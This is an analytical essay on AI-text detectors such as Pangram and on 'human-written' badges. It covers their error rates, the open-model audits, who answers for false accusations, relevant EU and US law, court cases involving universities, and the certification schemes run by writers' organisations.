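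To rule this out, the moderator bought old books that had no ebook on Amazon and no copy on archive.org, a digital library. The moderator then scanned the pages and converted the images to text with software from the AI company Mistral. The 45 books came to 2,883,616 words, which Pangram divided into 8,029 segments. It labelled one segment AI and three AI-assisted.

All four flags came from text that wasn't in the books. Mistral's software, itself a form of AI, had invented tables on blank pages. In *Double Duty Nurse*, for example, it put a table in Chinese on an empty page 2. Pangram had correctly flagged machine text that the tester didn't know was there. Without the page images, the moderator would have counted four false positives, a rate of about 1 in 2,000 segments, which is five times the rate Pangram states.

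With those four explained, Pangram made no errors on the books' own words. A detector that only recognised old texts from memory would have flagged nearly all of this text, so the test clearly rules out the worst case. Memorisation could still have a smaller benefit. By the rule of three, the error rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,700 segments, so familiar texts might have a somewhat lower rate than unfamiliar ones. If errors depend mainly on an author's style, the sample is at most 45 authors, and as many as 6% of authors could still be prone to false flags.

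### Why old text can't settle the matter

The books test how Pangram treats writing from the past. A Substack reader wants to know how it treats writing from 2026, and the false positive rate can rise even if the detector still clears every old book. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 texts by people who write as they did in 2021. Suppose also that 1% of today's human texts come from people who have picked up so many of a model's habits that it wrongly flags 5% of what they write. The overall rate is then

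$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0006$$

or about 6 in 10,000. The rate is six times as high, and no test on older text could reveal the increase. Nobody has measured the 1% or the 5%, which are only there to show how few changed writers it takes.

Articles written by people can now also contain AI-generated quotations. Russell and colleagues found one in a Calexico Chronicle article that Pangram rated human. The quotation was probably supplied to the local newspaper's reporter in a statement. A longer quotation could make up most of a segment, which Pangram might then flag as AI-generated. The flag would be right about the quoted words, but readers could easily take it as an accusation against the reporter. Op-eds from 2021 contain almost no such quotations, so testing a detector on them can't show how often this happens.

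The detector also changes. When a company retrains it to catch new language models, the new version may start to classify some human styles as AI. Testers can run each new version on the old books, but this would reveal new errors only on old prose.

A writer's own past work is a useful control. Russell and colleagues followed ten reporters, and the detector flagged none of their articles from before ChatGPT and about 40% of those from 2025. False positives are therefore unlikely to explain so large a rise, though a single flagged article could still be a false positive if the writer's style has changed.

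### What the open release lets outsiders inspect

Open Pangram lets outsiders examine much of what Pangram keeps secret about its commercial detector. The company released the weights of two models, the code that trained them, and a dataset with 60,000 examples for training, 2,400 for validation and 6,000 for testing. The human texts come from news, creative writing, Amazon and Google reviews, and educational web pages. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote or edited the other texts.

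An auditor can therefore search the training set for a disputed test text. Such a search would have settled the argument about the Commonwealth Prize if that argument had been about these models. The auditor can also see that the listed sources don't include personal newsletters and that all three language models date from 2025. Someone could remove one kind of text, retrain the detector and measure how its errors change. The models run on a MacBook, so a tester can change one word at a time and record thousands of scores.

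The release has already let two teams work without relying on Pangram's description of its data. Bao and colleagues trained their word-level detector on the released data, and Shan and colleagues used the released editing instructions to produce their own collection of edited texts.

But the open models are not the ones behind a Substack scan. Pangram's own figures show how far they differ from the commercial version of the time:

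| Test | Pangram 3.2 | Open model, 3 billion weights | Open model, 355 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 91 human texts wrongly flagged | 0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Share of 2,058 human texts wrongly flagged | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Share of 7,942 AI texts missed | 0.7% | 6.2% | 28.8% |

Finding a fault in an open model gives an auditor good reason to suspect the same fault in the commercial one, but doesn't prove it. For example, Open Pangram flagged old web pages that Pangram 4 cleared. The commercial model may also have faults that the open one lacks, because the two differ in their weights and may differ in their training texts.

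The 0.2% rate in the middle row comes from Pangram's own test of its commercial product, yet it is about 20 times the company's headline figure of 1 in 10,000. Pangram chose the cut-offs for these comparisons to balance both kinds of error, so the detector that customers use may flag fewer human texts. Outsiders can't calculate how many fewer without the detector's scores.

Pangram's terms forbid commercial use of the open models, and the company says nobody should use them to enforce AI policies in schools or workplaces. These limits are sensible given the models' error rates, but they mean that outsiders can't inspect the detectors used to decide people's cases.

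### Does a verdict need reasons?

Critics argue that a person can't contest a judgement that comes without reasons. A student accused of plagiarism can look at the matching source and reply that she put the passage in quotation marks, but a student whose essay is labelled "100% AI" has no comparable evidence to answer. Rudin makes a more general case for using models that people can read, instead of black boxes, in decisions that seriously affect people. She argues that an explanation added afterwards can't be fully faithful to a black box, because a fully faithful one would be the model itself. Her examples include COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It takes more than a hundred inputs, and a typing error in one of them can distort a score unnoticed.

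A readable detector would be something like the 14-feature classifier of Shan and colleagues. That classifier is roughly 90% accurate, so if its mistakes fell equally on human and AI texts, it would wrongly flag about one human text in ten. Rudin argues that readable models often perform as well as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, but for detecting AI prose the readable model performs much worse. She also describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with examples from their training data. A text detector built that way could show writers which AI passages their own resembled, though developers would still have to show that it was as accurate as current products.

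Readable reasons also have limits. In Shan and colleagues' classifier, some features had large weights but contributed little to its accuracy, so a list of weights could mislead a writer about what mattered. If the stated reason is that an essay uses an unusually varied vocabulary very evenly, the writer can confirm this and still have written every word. The reason would show a disciplinary panel that the case rests on style alone, but it wouldn't give the writer a fact to disprove.

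In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that carefully measured accuracy matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. They had good evidence that the drugs helped, while plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. Defenders of detectors can similarly argue that if a detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, people can rely on it without knowing why it flags a text, as they rely on many blood tests.

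London's argument requires that people use a system only for the task and population on which somebody has validated it. Pangram nearly meets this condition for fully AI-written text and for human web pages from before 2022, but not yet for human writing from 2026 or for drafts that a model has lightly edited. A result for version 3.2 also doesn't validate version 4.1, just as a laboratory that changes its blood test has to check the new one. A doctor can often confirm a positive screening result with a different kind of test, but a second classifier trained on similar texts is a poor equivalent.

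London has the stronger argument about trust, because a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the classifier reached its verdict is worse than no explanation. But relying on measured accuracy makes secrecy harder to defend. Pangram could keep its weights private and still let outsiders measure its errors if it kept old versions available, attached a version number to every verdict, and gave independent testers enough access to check each kind of text separately.

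People can also contest some verdicts when the detector gives no reasons. The book moderator overturned four flags by checking the page images, without knowing the network's weights. A writer can likewise contest a flag if the scan included someone else's quotation, or if the detector's maker never tested it on her kind of text. Measured accuracy is much less help to a writer whose essay was scanned correctly, in a well-tested genre, and flagged anyway. She can point out that the detector sometimes flags human writing by mistake, but she can't show from the verdict that it did so in her case.

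## Who should decide, and who answers for a wrong verdict?

Suppose a retired nurse writes a 300-word post herself and publishes it. A reader who dislikes her argument scans the post with Pangram, which labels it 100% AI, then shares a screenshot of the result with the word "fraud". The nurse needs somebody who can correct the verdict, and that may be a different person at each step, from the scan to the shared screenshot.

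| Step | Who chooses | Who profits | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector classifies the post | Pangram, which picks the training texts and cut-offs | Pangram, through fees | Pangram, in a later version |
| The platform offers the scan | Substack | Substack, if readers pay more for human writing | Substack, or the writer if she reports the scan |
| A reader runs the scan | The reader | The reader, if the result is right | The reader, by looking at more of her work |
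| Someone publishes the result | The person who posts it | That person, in attention, and Pangram, in publicity | Only that person and those who shared it |

The nurse suffers most of the harm at every step. Retraining the detector may spare the next writer but won't help her, and the screenshot will still circulate after the scan is removed from Substack. Pangram's reputation suffers a little if the mistake becomes widely known, but accusations also bring it customers. DeBoer bought a Pangram licence to answer his accuser, and Requarth says other authors sign up to check their own writing for false positives. The company is doing well in any case. CJR reports that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures raised nine million dollars for it in July 2026, the month of the Substack launch.

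Spero compared Pangram to an airport scanner when defending it against criticism over deliberately provoked errors. Tech Trenches replies that an airport alarm only prompts an operator to look inside the bag, and the traveller faces no consequences until then. On Substack, nobody has to check the detector's verdict before making an accusation.

A reader who uses a detector may resemble an airport scanner's operator, but works without the same safeguards. Airports train their operators, require them to look inside the bag and don't let them post the traveller's photograph online. An operator can also see, on opening the bag, that the gun is a toy, and let the traveller catch her flight. A reader who wants to check the detector's verdict has only the text it has already judged. To learn more, he would need the nurse's drafts, or at least a conversation with her.

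### What vendors tell their customers

Detection companies warn customers not to rely on a score alone. In a February 2024 technical report that Spero co-wrote and Requarth quotes, Pangram "strongly" discourages using its classifier as the "sole arbiter" of academic integrity, because every detector has some false positives. Turnitin says in its guidance that its tool should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Originality.ai's terms go further and forbid customers to use a result about a person for any purpose with a "legal or material impact" on that person, including decisions about education and employment.

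Originality.ai's terms, taken literally, rule out much of what people buy a detector for. A magazine that drops a freelancer over a score, for example, has had a material impact on the freelancer. The terms make the magazine responsible for that decision, though the company still sells it the scan. Pangram's and Turnitin's warnings are easier to follow, since a teacher can ask for notes or question a student about the essay, but a Substack reader usually has no other evidence.

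Two years after the 2024 report, Spero was posting Pangram results about named journalists on social media, where he calls himself a "slop janitor". He introduced his chart of one journalist's 871 articles with the words "Receipts below". Jenna Russell, the newspaper study's lead author, replied with a link to its searchable database. She later told James Taranto that her team reports trends and doesn't accuse anyone of using AI.

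Pangram defends its detector partly on technical grounds. Spero says it picks up "signals much deeper than surface-level style". Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* concedes that many detectors still have "alarming false positive rates" but calls some of the latest ones incredibly reliable. On this view, the 2024 warning described a weaker product. Spero also told CJR that the spread of AI in writing creates a need for transparency and accountability, and that he hopes Pangram will help meet it. Newspaper readers do have an interest in knowing whether a model wrote an article published under a journalist's name.

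The chart is also much better evidence than a single score, but 871 verdicts from one classifier are all the same kind of evidence, not the "other evidence" the 2024 report called for. An editor with that chart could have asked the journalist for drafts before anyone published an accusation. Requarth suspects that the accuser is either on a sincere crusade and too confident in his product or running a clever publicity campaign, and says he can't tell which. Either way, the journalist's accuser sells the tool behind the accusation.

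### Should readers judge for themselves?

Sam Illingworth thinks a machine should never decide whether a person stands behind a text. In The Slow AI's *Substack’s AI Detector and the Return of the Witch Hunt*, he writes, "We are outsourcing a judgement that was supposed to stay human." Readers used to judge for themselves whether a piece felt alive, and he fears they will lose this skill if they hand the task to a detector. Anyone who wants to know how a piece came about can ask its writer. Illingworth would keep Substack's "How I make this" statements and drop the scan.

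Illingworth also ran the scan on that same post. It scored 100% AI as published, and 100% human after he put it through a free "humaniser", a tool that rewrites text to get past detectors. This shows that evasion is easy, but not that the original score was a false positive, because he says he uses AI for research, editing and the occasional phrase. That statement is still hard to reconcile with a score of 100% AI. The detector may have exaggerated the effect of the editing, or his statement may understate it, and there is no way to tell which from the text alone.

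His objection in principle doesn't depend on errors. Hybrid Horizons, a newsletter whose author writes with AI and discloses it, grants that Pangram may be right and argues that this makes matters worse: "A weak detector gets ignored. A strong one gets believed." A reader can learn something from a correct score about how the prose was produced, but not whether the writer checked the study she cites or will answer for the claim if it proves false. "Standing behind a text" normally means doing both, and Illingworth is right that no percentage measures either.

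One reply is that a scan only informs readers, who still decide for themselves. Substack shows the result only to people who request it, and Best tells them to make their own judgements. Hybrid Horizons accepts that some readers want prose no model has touched and are entitled to that preference. They often can't identify such prose by reading carefully, as the editors of the World History Encyclopedia found before they adopted Pangram. A reader who sees the result can still read the post, ask the writer about it and decide that he doesn't care, so removing the scan would give him less information without giving him more freedom.

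Human judgement also harms writers. Tech Trenches describes an experiment in which Haoran Chu and colleagues showed 644 Americans invented college applications. The participants were more likely to suspect international students of using AI, especially if the writing had features that sound machine-made. Alvis reports in *Judge, Jury, AI* that literary agents withdrew a debut thriller in the summer of 2026 over suspected AI use. The agents ran no detector because they considered the technology too unreliable. Illingworth worries most about people who write in a second language. If Substack dropped the scan, these writers would still face readers' suspicions, and some would lose a result that might have cleared them.

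But participants in the same experiment who believed that an applicant had used AI rated that person lower on competence, sociability, morality and likely future success, which is evidence against the claim that a scan decides nothing. Readers who trust a score may judge a writer in the same way. Nobody has published data on how often Substack readers unsubscribe after a scan, so it is unclear how much scores affect what readers do.

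### When a score counts as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Union's highest court ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

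The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article applies if three conditions hold:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing.
- It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always turned down loan applicants whose scores were too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

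A novelist can fall into the same gap between Pangram and a publisher. If the publisher automatically rejected every manuscript that scored above a cut-off, a novelist in the EU could argue that the score was itself an automated decision. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless the person consents, a contract requires them or a law allows them, and it requires safeguards in each case. Under consent or a contract, these include the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The ruling concerned credit scores, so she would need a court to extend it, and she would also have to show that a score for a text counts as a judgement about its author.

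The ruling doesn't help the nurse. A subscriber who sees a percentage and perhaps stops reading has no legal effect on her and does her far less harm than a refused loan would. She could be badly hurt if a hundred subscribers left after seeing a screenshot, but each would have decided separately, so she would have no single automated decision to contest.

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't cover a reader's scan either. Article 17 requires a platform to give reasons, and to disclose any use of automated means, when it removes a post, demotes it or cuts off payments for it because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. Under Article 20, the writer can complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to software. Substack attaches no penalty to a reader's scan, so its writers get neither protection. LinkedIn's plan to rank detected AI posts lower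 comes much closer to triggering these duties, provided that LinkedIn bases the demotion on its terms.

### False advertising and false accusations

US regulators have so far challenged a vendor's advertising. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a complaint against Workado, which advertised its AI Content Detector as "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. Workado said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that its model could effectively classify only academic writing.

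Workado settled, and the final order bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. The company has to keep that evidence and send the FTC a compliance report each year for four years. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088.

The order binds only Workado, but other vendors that advertise error rates they can't support risk a similar complaint. Regulators could, for example, ask Pangram for the evidence behind its claimed rate of one error in 24,000 documents, which outsiders can't fully check. This kind of action protects people who buy detectors, but it gives nothing to people whom a detector wrongly flags. It also would not apply to an accurate detector that made one rare mistake about the nurse.

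Defamation law fits her case better because it covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. The reader who wrote "fraud" above the screenshot made his own statement and can't simply blame Pangram. Joseph Meadows, a defamation lawyer, told The Daily Record (2025) that AI developers, platforms and "anybody who's using AI to communicate thoughts" could face claims.

A well-known writer would have a harder time than the nurse, because public figures in the US have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the accuser knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Daily Record notes that this may be difficult when the accuser relied on an AI's output, unless there were clear red flags. DeBoer's experience suggests that one such flag might be a conflicting result. Someone who knew that Pangram had cleared a whole essay, but posted only its verdict on the one section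 it flagged, would find it hard to claim good faith.

In American defamation cases on matters of public concern, even private individuals generally have to prove that the statement was false. A writer who kept no drafts may have little evidence besides her word. Under English law, the accuser has to prove that the statement was true.

Suing the vendor raises the question of whether a score is a statement of fact. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) argues that American libel law depends on a statement's effect on an average reader, so a warning that the output may contain errors doesn't protect an AI company. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, recounts the best-known case, in which ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. A Georgia court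 nevertheless ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and he had not believed the claim.

Many people who run a scan will believe the result, which would help a writer distinguish her case from Walters's. Pangram could answer that "100% AI" is an estimate about a text, not an accusation of fraud. Substack might invoke Section 230, the US statute that shields platforms from liability for content others provide. No court appears to have decided a libel claim over a detector score.

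### What courts have asked of universities

Students have taken detector disputes to court more often than writers have. The most detailed ruling is *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), from the Supreme Court, Nassau County, a trial court in New York. Orion Newby, an autistic student in his first semester, wrote a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin scored it 100% AI, and his professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, which both gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written.

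Adelphi's academic integrity officer sent Newby to a plagiarism workshop. The notice said that the professor had found him responsible. But the professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to "make their own decision", and advised him to write back that the essay was not written by AI. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal. Unlike on Substack, several people were involved between the score and the penalty, but the professor and the office each treated the other as the decision-maker.

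In January 2026 the judge annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored his two contrary results and made the appeal meaningless by giving it to the officer who had ruled against him.

She did not rule that Turnitin was wrong or that universities may not use detectors. Two scores of 0% prove little about the essay, since a student can keep trying detectors until one clears him, but the university still had to consider those results and failed to. Adelphi had defended Turnitin in court as "reliable, accurate and an important tool", while the company told Newsday that its product is meant to be "one, but not the only, tool". Newby's mother said the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.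 The immediate penalty was only a workshop, but a second finding could have led to expulsion.

Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that a Minnesota appeals court upheld the expulsion of a doctoral student accused of using AI in an exam. He had a full hearing, with months of notice, an advocate and the chance to cross-examine witnesses. The hearing panel did not rely on detector evidence. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. Its other grounds were irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony, which gave the student something specific to answer. But the graders' ability to recognise AI writing had no measured error rate, so there was still a risk of a false positive without the detector.

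A student can also be punished for how they respond to an investigation. Archer's *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* describes a pending lawsuit by a French-born student at Yale's business school, who says that officials accused him of using AI in an exam and pressed him to confess falsely. Yale suspended him for a year, reportedly for not being forthcoming during the investigation rather than for cheating. A federal judge has so far refused to intervene. Even when nobody disputes that a student used AI, it may still be unclear whether they cheated. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the Dutch Council of State cleared one student of fraud although the thesis contained AI hallucinations, but did not clear two others.

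Detector results now also appear in disputes outside education. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), summarising a report by 404 Media, describes a Texas voter fraud case in which government lawyers submitted Pangram results and accused the other side of "defense by ChatGPT". The defence lawyers had already disclosed AI assistance in some of their filings, as a new local rule requires. They could at least answer the accusation before a judge, which a writer accused on social media can't do.

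### Universities that switched detectors off

Some universities stopped using detectors instead of building better procedures around them. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. According to Alvis, the university calculated that even the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed would mean about 750 wrongly flagged students a year, and it complained that it could not see how the tool worked. Hybrid Horizons reports that the University of Waterloo in Canada followed in September 2025 and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026.

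Vanderbilt's method for estimating false flags is still useful, but its result is dated. If students submit 75,000 human-written papers, a 1% error rate produces 750 false flags. Pangram's stated rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce seven or eight. A university might decide that it can investigate eight cases properly, with a hearing for each student. But the complaint about opacity applies to Pangram as much as it did to Turnitin.

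The University of Texas at Austin was unusually explicit about who pays for a mistake. According to Requarth, it prohibited all third-party AI detection software for evaluating student work and warned staff who buy such tools with their own credit cards that they may be "personally liable" for damages and legal costs. A professor there has to weigh that risk before scanning an essay, while a Substack reader who posts a screenshot of a detector's result risks almost nothing.

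Waterloo and Curtin directed their staff towards evidence of learning, better-designed assessments and openness about AI use. Universities can do this because they set the tasks and can watch students work or question them afterwards. Substack does neither, so it has no equally good alternative to scanning. But it could make accusers more accountable, for example by requiring anyone who posts a scan of another writer's work on its feed to link to the full text and include the writer's reply.

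## What does a "human-written" badge certify?

A writer who fears being accused of using AI can try to prevent the accusation with a badge. Some badges depend on a detector's score. Others involve no technical test and depend on an attestation, a signed statement from the writer about how she made the work. Both ideas go back at least to August 2023, when Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* looked at two early services. One charged $50 a year for a seal for authors who pledged not to use AI. The other planned to test texts and would have accepted a text that was only half human-written.

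### Badges that depend on a score

Verify My Writing, a company founded by the journalist Derek Newton, sends each text to a detection company such as Pangram and turns the result into a human score from 0 to 100. A score of 95 or more earns a "certified human written" seal, according to the publishing commentator Jane Friedman. Newton told the novelist Bartz (2026), in the interview *We needed a way to take AI use away from accusation*, that a score of 80 means the system rates 80% of the text as human-written with confidence and the rest as highly doubtful. On that reading, a 90,000-word novel could earn the seal with 4,500 doubtful words, about the length of a chapter.

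Newton says the company runs more than one detector on about a tenth of its scans, to check its scores. Business Wire reports that each certificate applies to one document as scanned on one day, and that a QR code links to the record. Screenwriters can get a discount through their international association, according to No Film School's *Verify My Writing/ISA Create a Way to Certify Human Screenwriters*, and they choose whether producers and the public can view the result.

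GPTZero's "Certified Human" badge covered a whole newsletter. Writers scanned their own posts and sent the company the results. In the list that GPTZero compiled in November 2024, the newsletter The Truth About Cancer had the badge with 27 posts rated human and two rated likely AI. ByteByteGo had eight posts rated human and three rated likely AI, and it did not have the badge. A subscriber who relied on the badge when reading one of The Truth About Cancer's two flagged posts would have wrongly concluded that GPTZero had rated that post human. The detector also hadn't checked any of the newsletter's medical claims.

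Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'* that Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, agreed in June 2026 to buy GPTZero. If the badge continues, a company known for its writing assistant will back it.

Winston AI, a third detection company, sells a HUMN-1 Certification badge for entire websites, with a free trial that checks ten random posts a month. Even a perfect detector would often miss AI writing with a sample that small. If a model wrote one in ten posts on a large site, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time.

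### Badges that depend on a signature

The best-known attestation is Human Authored, a trademark of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. An author enters the book's details, signs a licence agreement and receives a numbered mark for the cover, as Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) describes. Anyone can look the title up in a public database. Members pay nothing, and since March 2026 non-members have been able to register books for $10 a title, after an outside company has checked their identity. The Authors Guild limits authors to ten titles a year unless it gives special permission. It also sells licences in bulk to publishers.

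The Authors Guild does not test the books that authors register for its "Human Authored" badge. Its *Human Authored FAQ* says the Guild knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. An author who registers an AI-written book breaks the licence, infringes the trademark and may be committing consumer fraud.

Writers' organisations in Britain and Canada have since started their own versions. The British figures come from Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026), the American figures from Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*, and the Canadian figure from Degen's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026).

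| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2025 for members, March 2026 for others | March 2026 | November 2026 |
| Who can register | Any author of a book published in the US | Members of the Society of Authors | Members of the Writers' Union of Canada |
| Which books | Any year, including co-written books | 2020 onwards | 2020 onwards, one author only |
| AI help before the writing starts | Outlining and brainstorming "at a very high level" | Research and brainstorming | Research, brainstorming and outlining |
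| Uptake | Over 3,000 authors and 5,000 titles by March 2026 | Over 1,400 authors and 2,000 titles by September 2026 | Close to 100 authors by the morning after launch |

About 11% of the Society of Authors' 12,500 members joined the badge scheme in its first six months. One of them, Edwards (2026), worries in *Proud to be a Human Author* that readers will now suspect his older books, which are not eligible.

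The three schemes share a name, so readers who know only the name have no reason to expect that their rules on planning with AI differ. The American definition originally allowed AI for brainstorming and outlining. The Authors Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explains that the Guild deleted both words after authors objected, because a detailed AI outline could replace much of the author's own creative work. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* still list outlining as acceptable, along with any other use that doesn't generate text. A novelist who had a chatbot plan her book chapter by chapter could therefore register it in Canada, but under the American guidance the same book would be contrary to the spirit of the mark.

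Belgian publishers are considering their own no-AI mark. Austrian publishers rejected a blanket "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and instead put a duty to disclose AI use into a model contract, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Readers may not learn what authors disclose to publishers under such a contract.

### A certificate for an AI-written story

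In spring 2026 Ron Charles, who writes a newsletter on Substack, interviewed Newton by phone about Verify My Writing. He gave the transcript to ChatGPT and asked for a 500-word story in his own voice. Then he submitted the result to Verify My Writing, paid $10 and received an authenticity certificate for "100% Human Based" text. The whole process took 90 seconds. He published the story and revealed at the end that AI had written all of it.

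Bartz had published her interview with Newton a few weeks earlier and had called his service "the real deal". After Charles's post, she added a note at the top saying that, without a confession or a leftover prompt, "you simply cannot be sure". Newton had told her that another writer trained a bot to imitate him and that the system caught every imitation. Neither story shows how often AI text gets a certificate. But Pangram missed about a tenth of the imitations in Epoch AI's test, so Charles's result was not a fluke.

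Verify My Writing advertises an error rate of "one in 10,000 at the paragraph level" and gives this as 99.9999% accuracy, but the correct figure is 99.99%. More importantly, the company offers the number in answer to a question about false positives, so it describes how rarely the detector will refuse honest writers. Readers who see a certificate need the false negative rate, which is how often the detector passes AI text as human.

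GPTZero also emphasizes false positives, stating a rate below one in 50,000 essay-length texts for version 5.0 of its detector. It offers $1,000 to the first person who finds a human text of 750 words from 2020 or earlier that the detector calls AI, and $100 for each accepted shorter example. These prizes are a good way to expose wrongful accusations, but neither covers AI text that the detector calls human, which is the error that would devalue a badge.

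### How much should a badge persuade a reader?

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a badge. Half wrote their own texts, and the other half had a model do it. The detector passes 99.9% of the human texts and 10% of the AI texts, so the badge goes to 999 human writers and 100 AI users. A reader who sees the badge can be 91% confident that a person wrote the text, compared with 50% before seeing the badge.

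Now suppose that applicants can try again after a refusal. If every attempt has a separate 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

With ten attempts each, 650 of the AI users get the badge. The number of human writers with one barely changes, and the reader's confidence falls to about 61%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the actual rise in AI users with badges could be smaller or larger.

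The result also depends on who applies. The table shows, for three groups of applicants, how likely a text with a badge is to be human-written.

| Share of applicants who used AI | 10% of AI texts pass | 65% of AI texts pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 86% |
| 50% | 91% | 61% |
| 80% | 71% | 28% |

A lower false positive rate hardly improves these numbers. If the detector passed 99.99% of human texts instead of 99.9%, the 91% figure would barely change. Halving the pass rate for AI texts, from 10% to 5%, would raise it to 95%.

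Economists would call the badge a signal. A signal separates honest people from impostors if impostors must spend much more money or effort to get it, as someone with no talent for physics must work harder for a physics degree. If each attempt at the badge costs $10, an honest writer almost always pays $10, while an AI user with a 10% chance of passing each time pays $100 on average. The extra $90 is trivial compared with the months of work that the model saved on a book.

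Badge sellers could make the badge a stronger signal by limiting attempts or printing the number of attempts on the certificate. Newton told Bartz that his company's systems don't retain submitted writing, so the company can't tell whether someone has scanned a text once or a hundred times. Writers have good reason to want that policy, because it protects unpublished manuscripts. But it means the company would have to count attempts by customer, and a customer can open a second account unless someone checks identities.

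### What the words don't reveal

A badge can also mislead when the detector is right. African Tech Roundup's *The badge says "fully human"* describes a Substack scan that its writer ran in August 2026 on his own article about digital humanities. The scan rated the article 0% AI, 0% AI-assisted and 100% human, although he had used four AI tools. Fathom recorded and transcribed the interviews, Perplexity and NotebookLM helped with research and fact-checking, and Claude sub-edited the finished piece.

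Only Claude's edits could have left traces in the wording, because the other three tools contributed no sentences. He doesn't say how extensive the edits were, and if Claude merely corrected a few slips, "fully human" was a fair description of the prose. But if one of the other tools had supplied a false date or missed a study that contradicts his argument, the scan would have returned the same green bar.

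An attestation could cover this kind of help, since the writer knows about it and can be asked about it. Human Authored mostly doesn't, because its definition covers only the text. The Authors Guild says in its guidance that having AI develop characters or plot falls outside the "spirit" of the mark, but an author whose chatbot invented the plot could still sign the definition truthfully. If the Guild wants to exclude such books, it needs to say so in the definition that authors sign.

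### The Authors Guild answers Jane Friedman

Although Friedman belongs to the Guild and has a marketing partnership with it, she wrote in March 2026 that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". She worries less about scammers than about established authors who hide their AI use or decide that their use doesn't count. After talking to small presses that scan their authors' work with Pangram, she had a hunch that 25% to 50% of works, particularly nonfiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

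Honest authors can also mistakenly declare a work human-written. One of her readers imagined a manuscript that took years to finish, and asked whether AI had fixed a sentence in the third draft or the first editor had used it without mentioning it. The Writers' Union of Canada won't advise authors on individual cases, and tells them they are making a legal declaration based on what they know of their own process.

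Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, sent a long reply, which Friedman published in full. Rasenberger thinks most authors are honest and that few would risk "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in liability to use a logo. Identity checks tie each registration to a real person, and the limit on titles hinders anyone who produces books by the hundred. She adds that certification marks often rely on contracts instead of tests, and compares Human Authored to marks such as "gluten free", "woman-owned" and Energy Star. In its FAQ, the Guild also notes that authors already promise in every book contract that the work is their own, and that publishers sign without checking.

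This is a better defence than the phrase "honor system" suggests, because even an unlikely penalty can deter people. If a false signature could cost an author $200,000 and had a one-in-a-hundred chance of exposure, the expected cost would be $2,000, probably more than the logo would earn for most books. An anonymous seller of AI-written books might ignore that risk, but would first have to pass an identity check.

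The comparisons are weaker. A laboratory can measure the gluten in a loaf or the electricity a fridge uses without relying on the manufacturer's word. "Woman-owned" is closer because it concerns facts outside the product, but an inspector can still check the company's ownership records. A plagiarised author may recognise her own sentences and complain, but nobody will recognise sentences that a model has just produced, so a false promise about AI is much less likely to be discovered.

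Trademark law therefore helps the Guild far more against sellers who copy the logo than against authors who register and lie. If a seller uses the logo without registering, the book will be missing from the database, and the Guild can ask Amazon to remove it without proving how anyone wrote it. If an author registers and lies, the Guild has to prove that AI generated the text, and the Guild itself says no reliable test exists. It would need a confession, a prompt left in the book or someone who watched the author work.

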